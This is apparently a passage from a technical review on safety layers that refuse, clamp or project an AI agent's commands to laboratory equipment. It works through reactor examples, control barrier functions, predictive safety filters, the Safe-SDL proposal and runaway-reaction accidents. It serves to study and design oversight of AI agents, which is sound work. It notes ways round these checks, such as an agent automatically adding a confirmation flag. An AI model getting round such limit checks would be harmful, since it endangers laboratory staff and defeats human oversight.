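The argument applies to laboratory processes that keep changing without new commands, such as a reaction that heats itself or a sealed vessel filling with gas. It is weaker for a beaker of stable solution or a trap full of ions, which, unlike a car moving at constant speed, may be safe if left at the last setting.

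The method itself would be harder to transfer. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard in simulators that reliably showed whether an action led to failure, and they acknowledge that many fields lack such simulators. A chemistry agent may be testing a reaction because no one knows how it will behave. The trapped-ion laboratory's simulator would not help, since it reproduces the commands to the hardware but not the physics of the ions.

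ReGuard still failed in 18.8% of the driving runs when it steered continuously, and it has no formal guarantee of safety. Its monitor detected only 56% of the actions that its fallback could not recover from. For a known hazard, engineers can often choose a fixed fallback, such as stopping the heater and opening the coolant valve, without training a model to find one.

### A request for more coolant than the pump can deliver

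A refusal can also block a command that would have made the apparatus safer. Suppose coolant flows through a reactor's jacket at 2 L/min, the reaction inside is heating up, and the agent requests 12 L/min. The pump's maximum is 10 L/min. Refusing the command leaves the flow at 2 L/min, while clamping it raises the flow to 10 L/min.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the reactor is heating. If the coolant is water and warms by 5 °C in the jacket, it removes about 42 kJ of heat per minute at 2 L/min. At 10 L/min it could remove up to 209 kJ per minute, although faster water would probably warm by less than 5 °C. Suppose the reaction releases 120 kJ per minute and the reactor's contents have the same heat capacity as 5 kg of water. At the lower flow, the temperature rises by about 3.7 °C per minute, so a reactor starting at 70 °C would reach its 80 °C limit in roughly 2 minutes and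 40 seconds.

The agent can still prevent the overheating if it responds in time. An error that includes the maximum, like those from PyMeasure's `strict_range`, would let it request 10 L/min immediately. If the error reads only "invalid value", the agent may need several attempts. An agent that runs only when new results arrive, as in Liu and colleagues' chromatography campaign, might not read the error until the reactor had overheated.

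Clamping can be worse than refusing, even for coolant. If the agent meant to request 1.2 L/min but misplaced the decimal point and requested 12, clamping to the 10 L/min limit would give more than eight times the intended flow. That could cool the reactor enough for the product to crystallise in it. The limit check receives the same number whether or not the agent made a mistake. In the notation of *Safe-SDL*, h = 10 − 12 = −2, which shows how far the request exceeds the limit but not whether the present flow is enough. To determine that, the software would also need the reactor's temperature and a rule about which direction is safer.

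A refusal can block a safer setting even when that setting is within range. For example, if an engineer had limited changes in a magnet's current to 5 A at a time, Osprey's step-size check would refuse a command to reduce the current from 50 A to zero, and the agent would have to send ten smaller commands. Osprey also has what its documentation calls a kill switch, which blocks all writes. This leaves the equipment running at its last settings and prevents the agent from turning it down.

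Osprey can require a person to approve a write, but it checks the limits first, so an operator would not be asked about a request for 12 L/min, even if they would have recognised it as a call for maximum cooling. dtollib's *Output safety model* describes a more flexible arrangement for laboratory input and output hardware. The software always refuses values that the device cannot physically produce. If a value is possible but outside a narrower safe range, the software returns an error, and the sender can confirm the value by repeating the command with `confirm=True`. With a safe maximum of 8 L/min, the agent could obtain 10 L/min by confirming it, but 12 L/min would still fail.

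A limit check can allow exceptional commands that include a confirmation, but this gives little protection if the agent adds the confirmation automatically. To avoid relying on the agent for urgent cooling, a laboratory can install an interlock, a separate safety circuit that opens the coolant valve when the reactor reaches, for example, 75 °C. The coolant would then flow even if the limit check had refused the agent's last request.

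## How a projection chooses the nearest safe value

Clamping a coolant request from 12 L/min to 10 L/min moves one number to its nearest limit. Projection extends this to commands with several settings and to limits on combinations of them. Krasowski and colleagues define it as a minimisation:

x* = the x in S that minimises dist(r, x)

Here r is the requested command, S is the safe set and x* is the command the software applies. If r is in S, the distance is zero and the request passes unchanged. An engineer can choose any measure of distance for "dist", and the result depends on that choice. The usual choice is straight-line distance, whose square is the sum of the squared changes to each setting.

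Clamping follows from this definition when each limit applies to only one setting. Suppose the reactor allows temperatures from 20 to 80 °C and dosing rates from 0 to 5 mL/min, and the agent requests 110 °C and 2.0 mL/min. The squared distance from the request to a temperature T and dosing rate q is:

(T − 110)² + (q − 2.0)²

The first term depends only on T and the second only on q, so the software can minimise them separately. Within the limits, the first is smallest at 80 °C and the second is zero at 2.0 mL/min. For any setting with lower limit l and upper limit u, the same reasoning gives x* = min(max(r, l), u), which is the formula for a clamp. The choice of units does not affect the result, because multiplying either term by a positive number does not move its minimum.

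For projection to give the same result as clamping, the distance must also treat the settings separately. An engineer who wants dosing to slow down whenever the temperature falls could add a third term, (ΔT − 40Δq)², where ΔT and Δq are the changes to the two settings. The nearest safe command would then be 80 °C and about 1.25 mL/min, even though 2.0 mL/min is within its limits. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, describe such distances with a matrix of weights and work out which weights reduce the projection to clamping.

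### "Nearest" depends on the units

A different reactor, built for higher temperatures, has the joint limit T + 20q ≤ 140. The agent requests 120 °C and 2.0 mL/min, which gives a total of 160. Either lowering the temperature to 100 °C or halving the dosing rate to 1.0 mL/min would remove the excess of 20, but a projection usually changes both settings.

The shortest path from the request to the line T + 20q = 140 meets the line at a right angle, so q falls by 20 units for every unit that T falls. If T falls by k, the total falls by k + 20 × 20k = 401k, so removing the excess of 20 requires k ≈ 0.05. The result is 119.95 °C and 1.0025 mL/min, or about (120, 1.0). Almost all of the correction falls on the dosing rate because a reduction of 1 mL/min adds as much distance as a reduction of 1 °C but lowers the total 20 times as much.

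An engineer might instead first divide T by 100 and q by 2, so that both numbers are close to 1. The same calculation then gives about 102.8 °C and 1.86 mL/min. Expressing the dosing rate in mL/h also changes the answer.

| Numbers used for the distance | Applied temperature | Applied dosing rate |
|---|---|---|
| °C and mL/min | 120 °C | 1.0 mL/min |
| °C and mL/h | 102 °C | 1.9 mL/min |
| T/100 and q/2 | 102.8 °C | 1.86 mL/min |

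All three results lie on the limit, and each is the nearest safe command by its own measure. An engineer can make any point between (100, 2.0) and (120, 1.0) the nearest by changing the relative weights of the two settings. Weighting each setting by its effect on the experiment's result may not be possible, because the agent may be running the experiment to find out that effect.

If the agent sends the two settings as separate commands, their order can affect the final settings. Suppose the reactor is at 60 °C with a dosing rate of 0.5 mL/min. If the agent requests 120 °C first, the total is 130 and the command passes. The software then cuts the request for 2.0 mL/min to 1.0 mL/min. If the dosing request comes first, it passes with a total of 100, and the software then cuts the requested temperature from 120 °C to 100 °C.

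### Safe sets with gaps and dents

A safe set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If a convex safe set includes its boundary, each request has exactly one nearest point in the set, measured by straight-line distance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes convexity for this reason.

Laboratory limits can break that assumption. For example, a stirrer might be safe up to 300 rpm and from 500 to 800 rpm, but shake its shaft at speeds in between. A request for 400 rpm is equally close to 300 and 500. A request for 399 rpm becomes 300 and one for 401 rpm becomes 500, so changing the request by 2 rpm can change the stirring speed by 200 rpm.

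A safe set can also have a dent in its boundary, which can leave two safe commands tied for nearest to the request. Suppose a reactor allows any temperature up to 100 °C if the dosing rate is at most 1.0 mL/min, and any dosing rate up to 3.0 mL/min if the temperature is at most 60 °C. The agent requests 80 °C and 2.0 mL/min. If the distance counts 20 °C as equal to 1 mL/min, two safe commands tie for nearest: 60 °C with 2.0 mL/min, and 80 °C with 1.0 mL/min. These are different experiments, and the choice between them may depend on a rounding error or on where the software starts its search.

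Engineers often avoid this problem by replacing the true safe set with a smaller convex set inside it, which Markgraf and colleagues call common practice. The stirrer could then use only one of its two speed ranges. For some choices, such as which solvent to use, there may be no sensible way to measure distance between the options, a difficulty Krasowski and colleagues note for choices from a list.

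### Control barrier functions

The projections above compare a setpoint with fixed limits, but a reactor can be within its limits and still be certain to exceed them, as the self-heating reaction showed. Control barrier functions address this by restricting how quickly a system may approach a limit. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. They define safety as a guarantee that a system starting inside a set of safe states never leaves it.

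The method restricts how fast h, the margin to a limit, may fall. A common form of the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

For the reactor with the 80 °C seal, h = 80 − T, so the rule becomes dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute at 70 °C, by 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C, and not at all at 80 °C.

Suppose the reaction warms the reactor by 0.4 °C per minute. At 70 °C, the heater is then allowed to add at most 0.6 °C per minute. If the agent requests enough power for 2 °C per minute, the software reduces the power to give 0.6 °C per minute. At 75 °C, it reduces the same request to 0.1 °C per minute. With a single heater, the method is therefore a clamp whose limit changes with the temperature, and identical requests can produce different applied values.

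With several heaters, pumps and limits, the software has to find the closest allowed combination:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh_j/dt + γh_j ≥ 0 for every limit j

Here u_AI is the agent's command and u is the command the software will apply. This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. Computers can solve such problems quickly enough to repeat the calculation as the apparatus changes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the solution changes gradually with the state of the system, without jumps like the stirrer's.

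The value of γ determines how early the software intervenes. If γ is 1 per minute, a reactor at 70 °C could heat by up to 10 °C per minute, so most requests would pass until the reactor was much closer to 80 °C. According to Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, filters that use only a precomputed safe set typically intervene at its boundary, whereas barrier functions let engineers tune the intervention.

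Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. At 78 °C, with γ at 0.1, the temperature may rise by only 0.2 °C per minute, but the reaction alone raises it by 0.4 °C per minute. The reactor would need cooling, which the heater cannot provide. For this reactor, 80 − T is a valid barrier function only if the equipment includes enough cooling, because the method requires that at least one available command always satisfies the rule. Krasowski and colleagues list the difficulty of finding a suitable barrier function as a disadvantage of the method.

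Limits can also conflict. One might require at least 6 L/min of coolant to control the temperature, while another allows at most 4 L/min to prevent crystallisation. Mousavi and colleagues show how to find such conflicts in advance for some systems, by comparing the highest minimum with the lowest maximum that the limits impose on each quantity. These conflicts depend on the limits and the state of the apparatus, so an agent cannot avoid them by making a more cautious request.

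A command may also have no immediate effect on the quantity it is meant to control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, includes a case in which even unlimited control power could not enforce the rule for this reason. Dosing substance B can create the same problem. The pump changes the amount of B in the reactor, and the reaction then releases heat over the following minutes, so the dosing rate does not affect the rate of heating at the moment of the command. More elaborate barrier functions can account for the intermediate steps, but they require a model of those steps.

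### Predictive safety filters

Like Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, a predictive safety filter tests whether the apparatus could still reach a safe condition after carrying out the agent's command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed one for reinforcement-learning agents in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. At each step, the filter uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of commands. Every predicted state must be within the limits, and the last must belong to a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the filter chooses the one whose first command is closest to the agent's and applies that first command.

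Suppose the reactor is at 70 °C and contains 6 mL of unreacted B. Each millilitre will warm it by 1 °C as it reacts, even with full cooling, so the temperature will reach 76 °C with no further dosing. The agent requests 3.0 mL/min for the next two minutes, which would add 6 mL and raise the final temperature to 82 °C. The filter would reduce the rate to 2.0 mL/min, so that if the pump stopped after two minutes, the temperature would peak at exactly 80 °C.

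If the filter finds no valid plan, it follows the rest of its previous plan. Once that runs out, the known controller takes over. It could, for example, stop the pump and cool the reactor. The apparatus stays safe but the experiment may end, since Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter is not meant to achieve the agent's goals. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) raises the related problem that this family of methods often judges safety by whether a backup manoeuvre exists, not by whether the original controller could safely continue.

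The guarantee depends on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits to allow for prediction errors, which grow as the filter plans further ahead. If the reactor's final temperature could be 1 °C higher than predicted, the filter would plan for 79 °C and reduce the dosing rate to 1.5 mL/min. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They propose a second optimisation that always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the filter works.

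### Safe-SDL's proposal for laboratories

*Safe-SDL* is the clearest proposal to use these methods in self-driving laboratories. It applies the quadratic program above to an AI system's commands, and describes the result as minimal intervention, "preserving scientific intent while preventing hazardous outcomes". The correction is minimal because the program selects the safe command closest to the agent's, by the chosen distance. But the program contains only the agent's command, the limits and a model of the apparatus, so it has no information about the purpose of the experiment.

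In the joint-limit example, the agent might be comparing several temperatures at a constant dosing rate of 2.0 mL/min. A run at 100 °C and 2.0 mL/min would fit the series, but all three projections in the table change the dosing rate. If the agent is instead testing whether a catalyst survives 120 °C, (120, 1.0) may answer the question, while (102.8, 1.86) does not. The two experiments need different distance measures, and for some other experiments no distance measure would help. For example, a run corrected to 80 °C cannot show whether a reaction starts above 100 °C.

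*Safe-SDL* also proposes a transaction protocol called CRUTD, modelled on databases, in which a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all. The agent creates a request. The software then reads the current state, locks the equipment the request needs, runs the request in a simulation, and tests the simulated results against the limits. If they pass, it carries out the command and confirms that "the achieved state matches the intended target within specified tolerances". If the test or the execution fails, the protocol aborts the request and records the failure.

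If the agent asks for 110 °C on a reactor with an 80 °C limit, the simulation exceeds the limit and the protocol aborts before the quadratic program can change the setpoint to 80 °C. Correction would matter mainly when the apparatus behaved differently from the simulation. Even then, *Safe-SDL* is inconsistent about the response. Its equations correct unsafe commands, but it describes the hardware layer, where it places the barrier functions, as refusing them.

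A corrected command could also fail the final confirmation. Suppose the protocol tolerates a difference of 2 °C, and the agent requests 85 °C, which passes a faulty simulation, but the barrier function holds the reactor at 80 °C. The 5 °C difference fails the confirmation, so the protocol treats a successful safety correction as a failed experiment. The protocol might abort the run even earlier, because it also stops runs that depart significantly from the simulation. If the software changed the target to 80 °C, the confirmation would pass, but it would no longer check whether the agent got what it requested. *Safe-SDL* does not specify which target to use.

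The paper's main example of a prevented accident uses refusal rather than projection. An AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once, and a simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The protocol rejects the command and prompts the planner to try a slower addition. The planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes the check. If the fastest safe addition took 12 minutes, projecting the original request would have set the time to exactly 12 minutes, with no safety margin.

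*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention and links it to UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but does not name the reaction. The four case studies in *UniLabOS* (2025) cover liquid handling, organic synthesis, battery electrolytes and the electrolysis of water, and none describes a prevented runaway reaction. UniLabOS does simulate commands before sending them, and it updates its record of a material's location only after the equipment confirms the transfer. It also has a protocol called CRUTD, but in UniLabOS the letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete.

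In the electrolysis study, the software protected the catalyst automatically. When dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 ppm, it switched the cell from a constant current of 1,500 mA to a constant voltage of 1.82 V, and the current fell to about 690 mA. The software used a fixed fallback and did not search for the nearest safe current.

*Safe-SDL* reports no measurements of its own framework and leaves deployment results to future versions. Its evidence consists of descriptions of existing systems and other researchers' tests of how well language models recognise laboratory hazards. These tests support its argument that laboratories should not rely on a model's judgement alone, but they do not compare correcting a command with refusing it. The paper proposes six measures for future use, including the rate of safety incidents and the share of safe operations that the software wrongly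 flags. None would show whether a corrected experiment still answered the agent's question, so the claim about scientific intent remains untested.

### Crowding at the boundary

Projection moves an unsafe command only as far as the edge of the safe set, so corrected commands collect there. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and an agent's temperature requests follow a bell curve centred on 75 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. About 31% of the requests exceed the limit, and a clamp would run all of them at exactly 80 °C. Krasowski and colleagues show the same pattern in reinforcement-learning agents, which try actions on the boundary disproportionately often.

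When an instrument has several settings, projection crowds unsafe requests together most at the corners of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for a convex safe set, all unsafe requests along a line perpendicular to the boundary project to the same point. At a corner, a whole wedge of requests projects to one point. In a reactor limited to 80 °C and 5 mL/min, every request above both limits becomes 80 °C and 5 mL/min, the hottest and fastest combination allowed. Whether that combination is chemically safe depends on more than the two separate limits. Getting the same result for many different requests also affects what the agent can learn.

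Small errors matter most at the boundary. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 2 °C too low, so the true temperature is 82 °C when the display shows 80. Any setpoint above 78 °C then overheats the seal. If the limit check refuses requests above 80 °C, only those between 78 and 80 °C cause overheating, about 7% of all requests. If it clamps them to 80 °C instead, about 38% of all requests cause overheating. The advantage of refusal shrinks if the agent responds to each refusal by requesting exactly 80 °C, as it might if the error message includes the limit.

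Rounding can also push a projected command over the limit. The projection to 102.8 °C and 1.86 mL/min lies exactly on the joint limit of 140. If the heater accepts only whole degrees and the pump only steps of 0.1 mL/min, ordinary rounding gives 103 °C and 1.9 mL/min, for a total of 141. The software has to round towards the safe side or check the command again after rounding. A heater that briefly overshoots its target would also exceed the limit unless its setpoint were a few degrees below the boundary.

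An engineer can reduce these risks by projecting onto a smaller safe set. If the software clamped requests to 77 °C, a thermometer error of 2 °C would bring the reactor to only 79 °C. But it would also change the 11% of requests that fall between 77 and 80 °C, which would all be within the seal's limit if the thermometer were accurate.

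## How changing one setting creates an unintended combination of conditions

The agent requested 110 °C and chose a dosing rate of 2.0 mL/min for a reactor at that temperature. If a clamp lowers the temperature to 80 °C and leaves the pump alone, the reactor runs at 80 °C and 2.0 mL/min, a combination that nobody chose. The combination also goes unchecked, because the reactor has no joint limit on temperature and dosing rate.

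Changing only the dosing rate or only the temperature matters because the dosing rate determines how fast substance B enters the reactor and the temperature determines how fast B reacts. If B enters faster than it reacts, it builds up. For some other pairs of settings, changing only one would not matter.

### Accumulation and the temperature after a cooling failure

Process engineers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of material that has been dosed but has not yet reacted. While the cooling works, it removes the heat of the reaction through the reactor wall. If the cooling fails, stopping the pump prevents more B from entering, but the B already in the reactor continues to react and heats the contents.

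ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from an expert commission of the Swiss chemical industry, explains how to estimate the result. The adiabatic rise, ΔT_ad, is how much the mixture would warm if it kept all the heat of the reaction. Multiplying it by the accumulated fraction X gives the rise still to come when the cooling fails. A safety lecture from Masaryk University (2020) adds this to the process temperature T:

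T_max = T + X × ΔT_ad

Lowering the temperature reduces T but slows the reaction, which increases X. According to ESCIS, a reaction usually becomes two to three times faster with each 10 °C of warming. Cooling a reactor from 110 °C to 80 °C would therefore slow the reaction 8- to 27-fold.

### The reactor at 110, 80 and 25 °C

Suppose the reactor contains a large excess of substance A, so that the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted B. The rate constant k is 0.5 per minute at 110 °C, and the adiabatic rise for the full 60 mL of B is 150 °C. The activation energy, which expresses how strongly temperature affects the rate, is 80 kJ/mol. The standard Arrhenius equation then gives k at any other temperature, with T in kelvin:

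k(T) = 0.5 × exp[−(80,000 / 8.314) × (1/T − 1/383)]

At 80 °C, k is about 0.059 per minute. For simplicity, the calculation assumes a constant reactor temperature from the start of dosing and leaves out the volume that B adds.

If the pump delivers B at a rate F, the unreacted amount n changes by dn/dt = F − kn. Solving this and dividing by the total dosed, Ft, gives the unreacted fraction after t minutes of dosing:

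X = (1 − exp(−kt)) / (kt)

At 80 °C and 30 minutes, kt is 1.78 and X is 0.47. If cooling failed at the end of dosing, the temperature would rise to 80 + 0.47 × 150, or about 150 °C.

| Response to the 110 °C request | Temperature during dosing | k (per minute) | Unreacted B after dosing | Temperature after cooling failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out as requested | 110 °C | 0.5 | 7% | 120 °C |
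| Clamped | 80 °C | 0.059 | 47% | 150 °C |
| Heating refused, dosing continues | 25 °C | 0.0004 | 99% | 174 °C |

Suppose the mixture starts to decompose at 140 °C, which releases more heat and produces gas. Only the run at 110 °C would stay below that temperature if the cooling failed. That run is still unacceptable, because 110 °C exceeds the reactor seal's limit. The clamp protects the seal during normal operation, but it creates a risk of decomposition that the original request did not have.

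These are worst-case temperatures, because a real reactor loses some heat through its walls, and a small laboratory vessel loses a larger share than a large industrial one. The 140 °C threshold is also a simplification. ESCIS warns that the temperature at which a decomposition seems to begin depends on the instrument's sensitivity and heating rate.

The danger lasts much longer after the refusal than after the clamp. With the clamp, at 80 °C, enough unreacted B builds up to reach 140 °C after about 21 minutes of dosing, and the amount falls below that level roughly 3 minutes after dosing ends. With the refusal, at 25 °C, there is enough B to reach 140 °C after 23 minutes, and it reacts so slowly that there is still enough for another 11 hours after dosing ends.

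If the agent reads the error and stops the pump within five minutes, the reactor contains only 10 mL of B, enough to warm it from 25 °C to about 50 °C. Refusing the whole script would have kept B out of the reactor.

The agent could also make matters worse by correcting its request too late. Suppose it reads the error after dosing has finished and requests 80 °C, which the limit check allows. Almost all of the B is still unreacted, so without cooling, the reaction at 80 °C would initially warm the contents by about 9 °C per minute. The equivalent rate in the run the agent planned would have been 5 °C per minute, because B would have reacted about as fast as it was added. Cooling equipment chosen for the planned run might not remove heat fast enough. If the cooling failed completely just as the reactor reached 80 °C, the temperature could rise to almost 230 °C.

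### Why a cooler reactor can be more dangerous

A limit check with only a maximum temperature treats every lower temperature as safe. ESCIS accepts this reasoning for physical operations such as drying and milling, where any reaction that releases heat is unwanted, but rejects it for chemical synthesis, because unreacted material can accumulate when a process is too cold for its intended reaction.

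In *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* (2018), Guo, Li and colleagues report that when a reaction is slow or releases a lot of heat, T_max tends to follow an S-shaped curve as the process temperature increases. An earlier related paper, *Investigation into Maximum Temperature of Synthesis Reaction and Accumulation*, combined a mathematical model with an experiment on an esterification, which forms an ester from an acid and an alcohol.

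In the reactor example with 30 minutes of dosing, T_max rises from 174 °C at a process temperature of 25 °C to about 190 °C at 50 °C. It then falls to about 120 °C at 100 °C, before rising again as the process temperature becomes the larger part of the total.

A stricter temperature limit can therefore increase the danger. If the seal tolerated only 60 °C and the software clamped the request to that value, about 85% of the B would be unreacted after dosing and T_max would be 187 °C. Refusing the request would have the same result if the reactor was already at 60 °C and dosing went ahead.

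The clamp's effect on T_max depends on how much heat the reaction releases. ESCIS gives 50 °C as the adiabatic rise for a typical heat of reaction. With that value, T_max would be 113 °C for the original request and 103 °C after clamping to 80 °C, so the clamp would make a cooling failure less severe. For this reaction rate and dosing time, the clamp increases T_max only if the adiabatic rise exceeds about 75 °C.

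### An explosion after overcooling

A 1996 accident in Huddersfield, England, began with a correction to a high temperature. *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate* (Partington and Waldram, 2001) describes the process, in which workers added nitrosyl sulfuric acid to a dissolved amine over five hours at 30 to 40 °C. The plant had made more than 100 batches a year for several years without incident.

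On the day of the accident, the addition heated the batch to 50 °C. The operators stopped the feed, cooled the reactor too far, and resumed the feed at 25 °C. The temperature fell to about 21 °C and then rose steadily to at least 60 °C. Soon afterwards the reactor burst and threw its lid about 150 metres, but nobody was injured.

Researchers later repeated the addition in a laboratory calorimeter, which measures the heat a reaction releases. At 50 °C, about 17% of the heat was released after the feed ended, compared with 28% at 40 °C and 80% at 30 °C. The permitted range was 30 to 40 °C, so lowering the temperature within that range could almost triple the heat released after the feed ended.

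Accumulation was only part of the cause. Partington and Waldram estimate that about 30% of the nitrosyl sulfuric acid was unreacted, too little to explain the violence of the explosion by itself. Their simulations reproduced the temperature rise only when they added about 34 kW of heat, perhaps from a steam valve that leaked or was left open. The accident supports the narrower claim that accumulation leaves a reactor more vulnerable to another fault.

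The plant relied heavily on manual control, and the operators' correction had an effect similar to that of a software clamp. It brought down an excessive temperature, but the feed then continued into a reactor that was too cold for it. AIChE's safety bulletin on the accident, *A process that is too cool may not be safe!* (2018), advises manufacturing staff that the lower temperature limit is as critical as the upper one.

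Setting a minimum reactor temperature would only partly help in the reactor example. It could stop the pump from dosing at 25 °C. But to keep T_max below 140 °C at the requested dosing rate, the reactor would have to be at about 85 °C or more, and its seal allows only 80 °C, so no permitted temperature is suitable for dosing 60 mL at 2.0 mL/min.

### Single limits and joint limits in chemistry

HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, advises companies to define the temperature, the cooling conditions and the time of addition needed to keep a reaction within safe limits. These quantities depend on each other. For the reactor, a joint limit that keeps T_max at or below 140 °C is:

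T + 150 × (1 − exp(−kt)) / (kt) ≤ 140

Since k depends on the temperature, each temperature has its own shortest dosing time t for the 60 mL of B:

| Reactor temperature | Shortest dosing time | Highest dosing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 110 °C (above the seal's limit) | 10 minutes | 6.0 mL/min |
| 80 °C | 38 minutes | 1.59 mL/min |
| 60 °C | 2 hours 3 minutes | 0.49 mL/min |
| 25 °C | 24 hours | 0.04 mL/min |

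A single limit on the dosing rate cannot replace this table. A maximum of 5 mL/min would allow dangerous accumulation at every temperature the seal permits. A maximum of 0.04 mL/min would be safe at 25 °C and above, but every experiment would take a day.

Software can apply limits on combinations of settings while an agent is choosing an experiment, so that, as with action masking, the later limit check has less to correct. *Optimal control of batch processes via a deterministic Q-learning method* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to find the fastest way to dose a reactor. The dosing rate has its own bounds, and the method also limits the total volume and the temperature the reactor would reach if the cooling failed. In *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022), Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues adapted two programs for planning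 experiments to accept any limits known in advance, including those that depend on several settings at once. They demonstrated the programs on a simulated synthesis in a flow reactor, where pumps push the reagents through continuously.

Some joint limits change during a run. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, study reactors in which the cooling equipment limits how fast a plant can add reagents. For a given state of the reactor, they define the allowed feed rates u as those that satisfy two conditions:

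0 ≤ u ≤ u_max and φ(n, u, t) ≤ 0

The first condition limits each feed separately. In the second, φ is the cooling needed to hold the planned temperature minus the maximum cooling the equipment can provide. φ depends on n, the amounts of material now in the reactor, so the same feed rate can be allowed early in a batch and forbidden later. If too much material has already accumulated, φ may be positive even with every feed at zero, in which case no feed rate satisfies the condition.

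Zhou and Matias propose a controller that reduces the feed when the temperature control system requires more cooling than is available, and restores it when capacity returns. In simulations of an industrial polymerisation, it completed batches about as quickly as a controller that repeatedly solved a detailed model of the process. The condition for reducing the feed covers only whether working equipment can hold the temperature, so a laboratory that wants protection against a cooling failure also needs the limit on T_max.

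To calculate the limits in the table above, an engineer needs the reaction rate at different temperatures and the adiabatic temperature rise. ESCIS recommends measuring accumulation in a reaction calorimeter, by comparing the share of the reagent added so far with the share of the total heat released. If a pump has delivered 60% of the reagent and the reaction has released 35% of its heat, the accumulated fraction is 25%. An agent exploring new reactions may not have these measurements for the reaction it is about to run.

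### What it costs to slow the pump

With the temperature clamped to 80 °C, software that enforces the joint limit could make the run safe by also reducing the dosing rate from 2.0 to 1.59 mL/min. Dosing would then take about 38 minutes. This rate leaves no safety margin, since T_max would be 140 °C, the temperature at which decomposition starts. Keeping T_max to 130 °C would extend dosing to about 48 minutes.

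The extra time can disrupt later steps. Suppose the agent's script stops the reaction at 40 minutes by adding another chemical. In the original plan, dosing ended 10 minutes before that, so almost no B would be left. With the slower pump, dosing ends only about 2 minutes before, and about 35% of the B would still be unreacted.

If the script instead switches the pump off at 30 minutes, as originally planned, the pump delivers only 47.7 mL, about 20% too little B. T_max would be about 136 °C, so a check on temperature alone would pass this run. But the ratio of A to B (the stoichiometry) is wrong. If the agent intended to use two molecules of A for each molecule of B, the actual ratio is 2.5 to 1. Even if all the B reacts, the run produces about 20% less product than the agent planned.

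A clamp on the dosing rate can cause the same error. If the agent requests 6 mL/min for 10 minutes and the pump's limit is 5 mL/min, the reactor receives 50 mL instead of 60 mL. If the agent had specified the total volume instead of the duration, the pump would have run for 12 minutes and delivered the full 60 mL.

When two pumps feed the same reactor, clamping one pump's flow rate changes the ratio of the two reagents throughout the run. In a flow reactor with streams of 4 and 6 mL/min, clamping the second to 5 mL/min changes the ratio from 1:1.5 to 1:1.25. The total flow also falls from 10 to 9 mL/min, so the mixture spends about 11% longer in the reactor. An agent comparing reagent ratios would also have changed the reaction time.

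ESCIS describes a polymerisation accident in which the ratio was much further off. Workers were supposed to add acrylic acid and sodium persulfate, which starts the polymerisation, over the same two hours. Because of a faulty pump or a blocked inlet, the reactor had received 80% of the acrylic acid but only 10% of the persulfate. A little more persulfate then started a runaway reaction. A small clamp would rarely produce so large a mismatch, but a refusal could if it kept one pump off while the other ran.

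### A clamped volume changes a concentration

The same problem occurs in experiments that release almost no heat. Suppose an agent is testing how an enzyme responds to an inhibitor. It tells a liquid-handling robot to mix 50 µL of a 3.0 mM inhibitor solution with 1,450 µL of buffer, for a final concentration of 0.10 mM. The robot dispenses at most 1,000 µL per command, so the software clamps the buffer to that volume.

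The total volume is now 1,050 µL instead of 1,500 µL, which makes the inhibitor concentration 0.143 mM, or 43% too high. The robot dispensed exactly 50 µL of inhibitor, as requested, but too little buffer, so every other ingredient of the inhibitor solution is also 43% too concentrated.

Refusal can produce a larger error here if the robot continues. If the software refuses the buffer after the robot has dispensed the inhibitor, the well contains the inhibitor at 3.0 mM, 30 times the intended concentration. If the script then adds the enzyme, the reaction runs under conditions nobody planned. But if the script stops and the error message gives the maximum volume, the agent can add the buffer in two portions of 1,000 and 450 µL. This restores the intended concentration and requires only one extra transfer.

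In reactions that do release heat, leaving out the solvent can be dangerous because the solvent absorbs some of the heat. Gakhar, Rowe and colleagues investigated a 2008 explosion at a pharmaceutical plant in Cork, Ireland, that killed one operator and seriously injured another. The immediate cause was a failure to add acetone to a reactor before adding another reagent. Without the acetone, the adiabatic temperature rise was higher than expected and the contents decomposed.

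Clamping the solvent volume is a partial omission of this kind. In the reactor example, if the clamp reduced the total mass by a third, the same reaction heat would raise the temperature by about 225 °C instead of 150 °C, assuming each gram takes the same amount of heat to warm. A limit on T_max based on the original recipe would then be too permissive.

### When a clamp is harmless

A clamp is harmless if the new combination is safe and the agent can still use the experiment to answer its question. This is easiest to show when the clamped setting has little effect on the others. For example, if a solution is well mixed at 600 rpm, clamping the stirrer from 900 to 800 rpm will probably not affect the result.

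Temperature clamps are less risky for fast reactions. If the reaction in the example were 100 times faster, only about 0.6% of the B would be unreacted after 30 minutes of dosing at 80 °C. T_max would then be about 81 °C, compared with 110 °C for the original request. ESCIS considers such reactions safer because they release heat only about as fast as the reagent arrives, so stopping the pump stops most of the heating.

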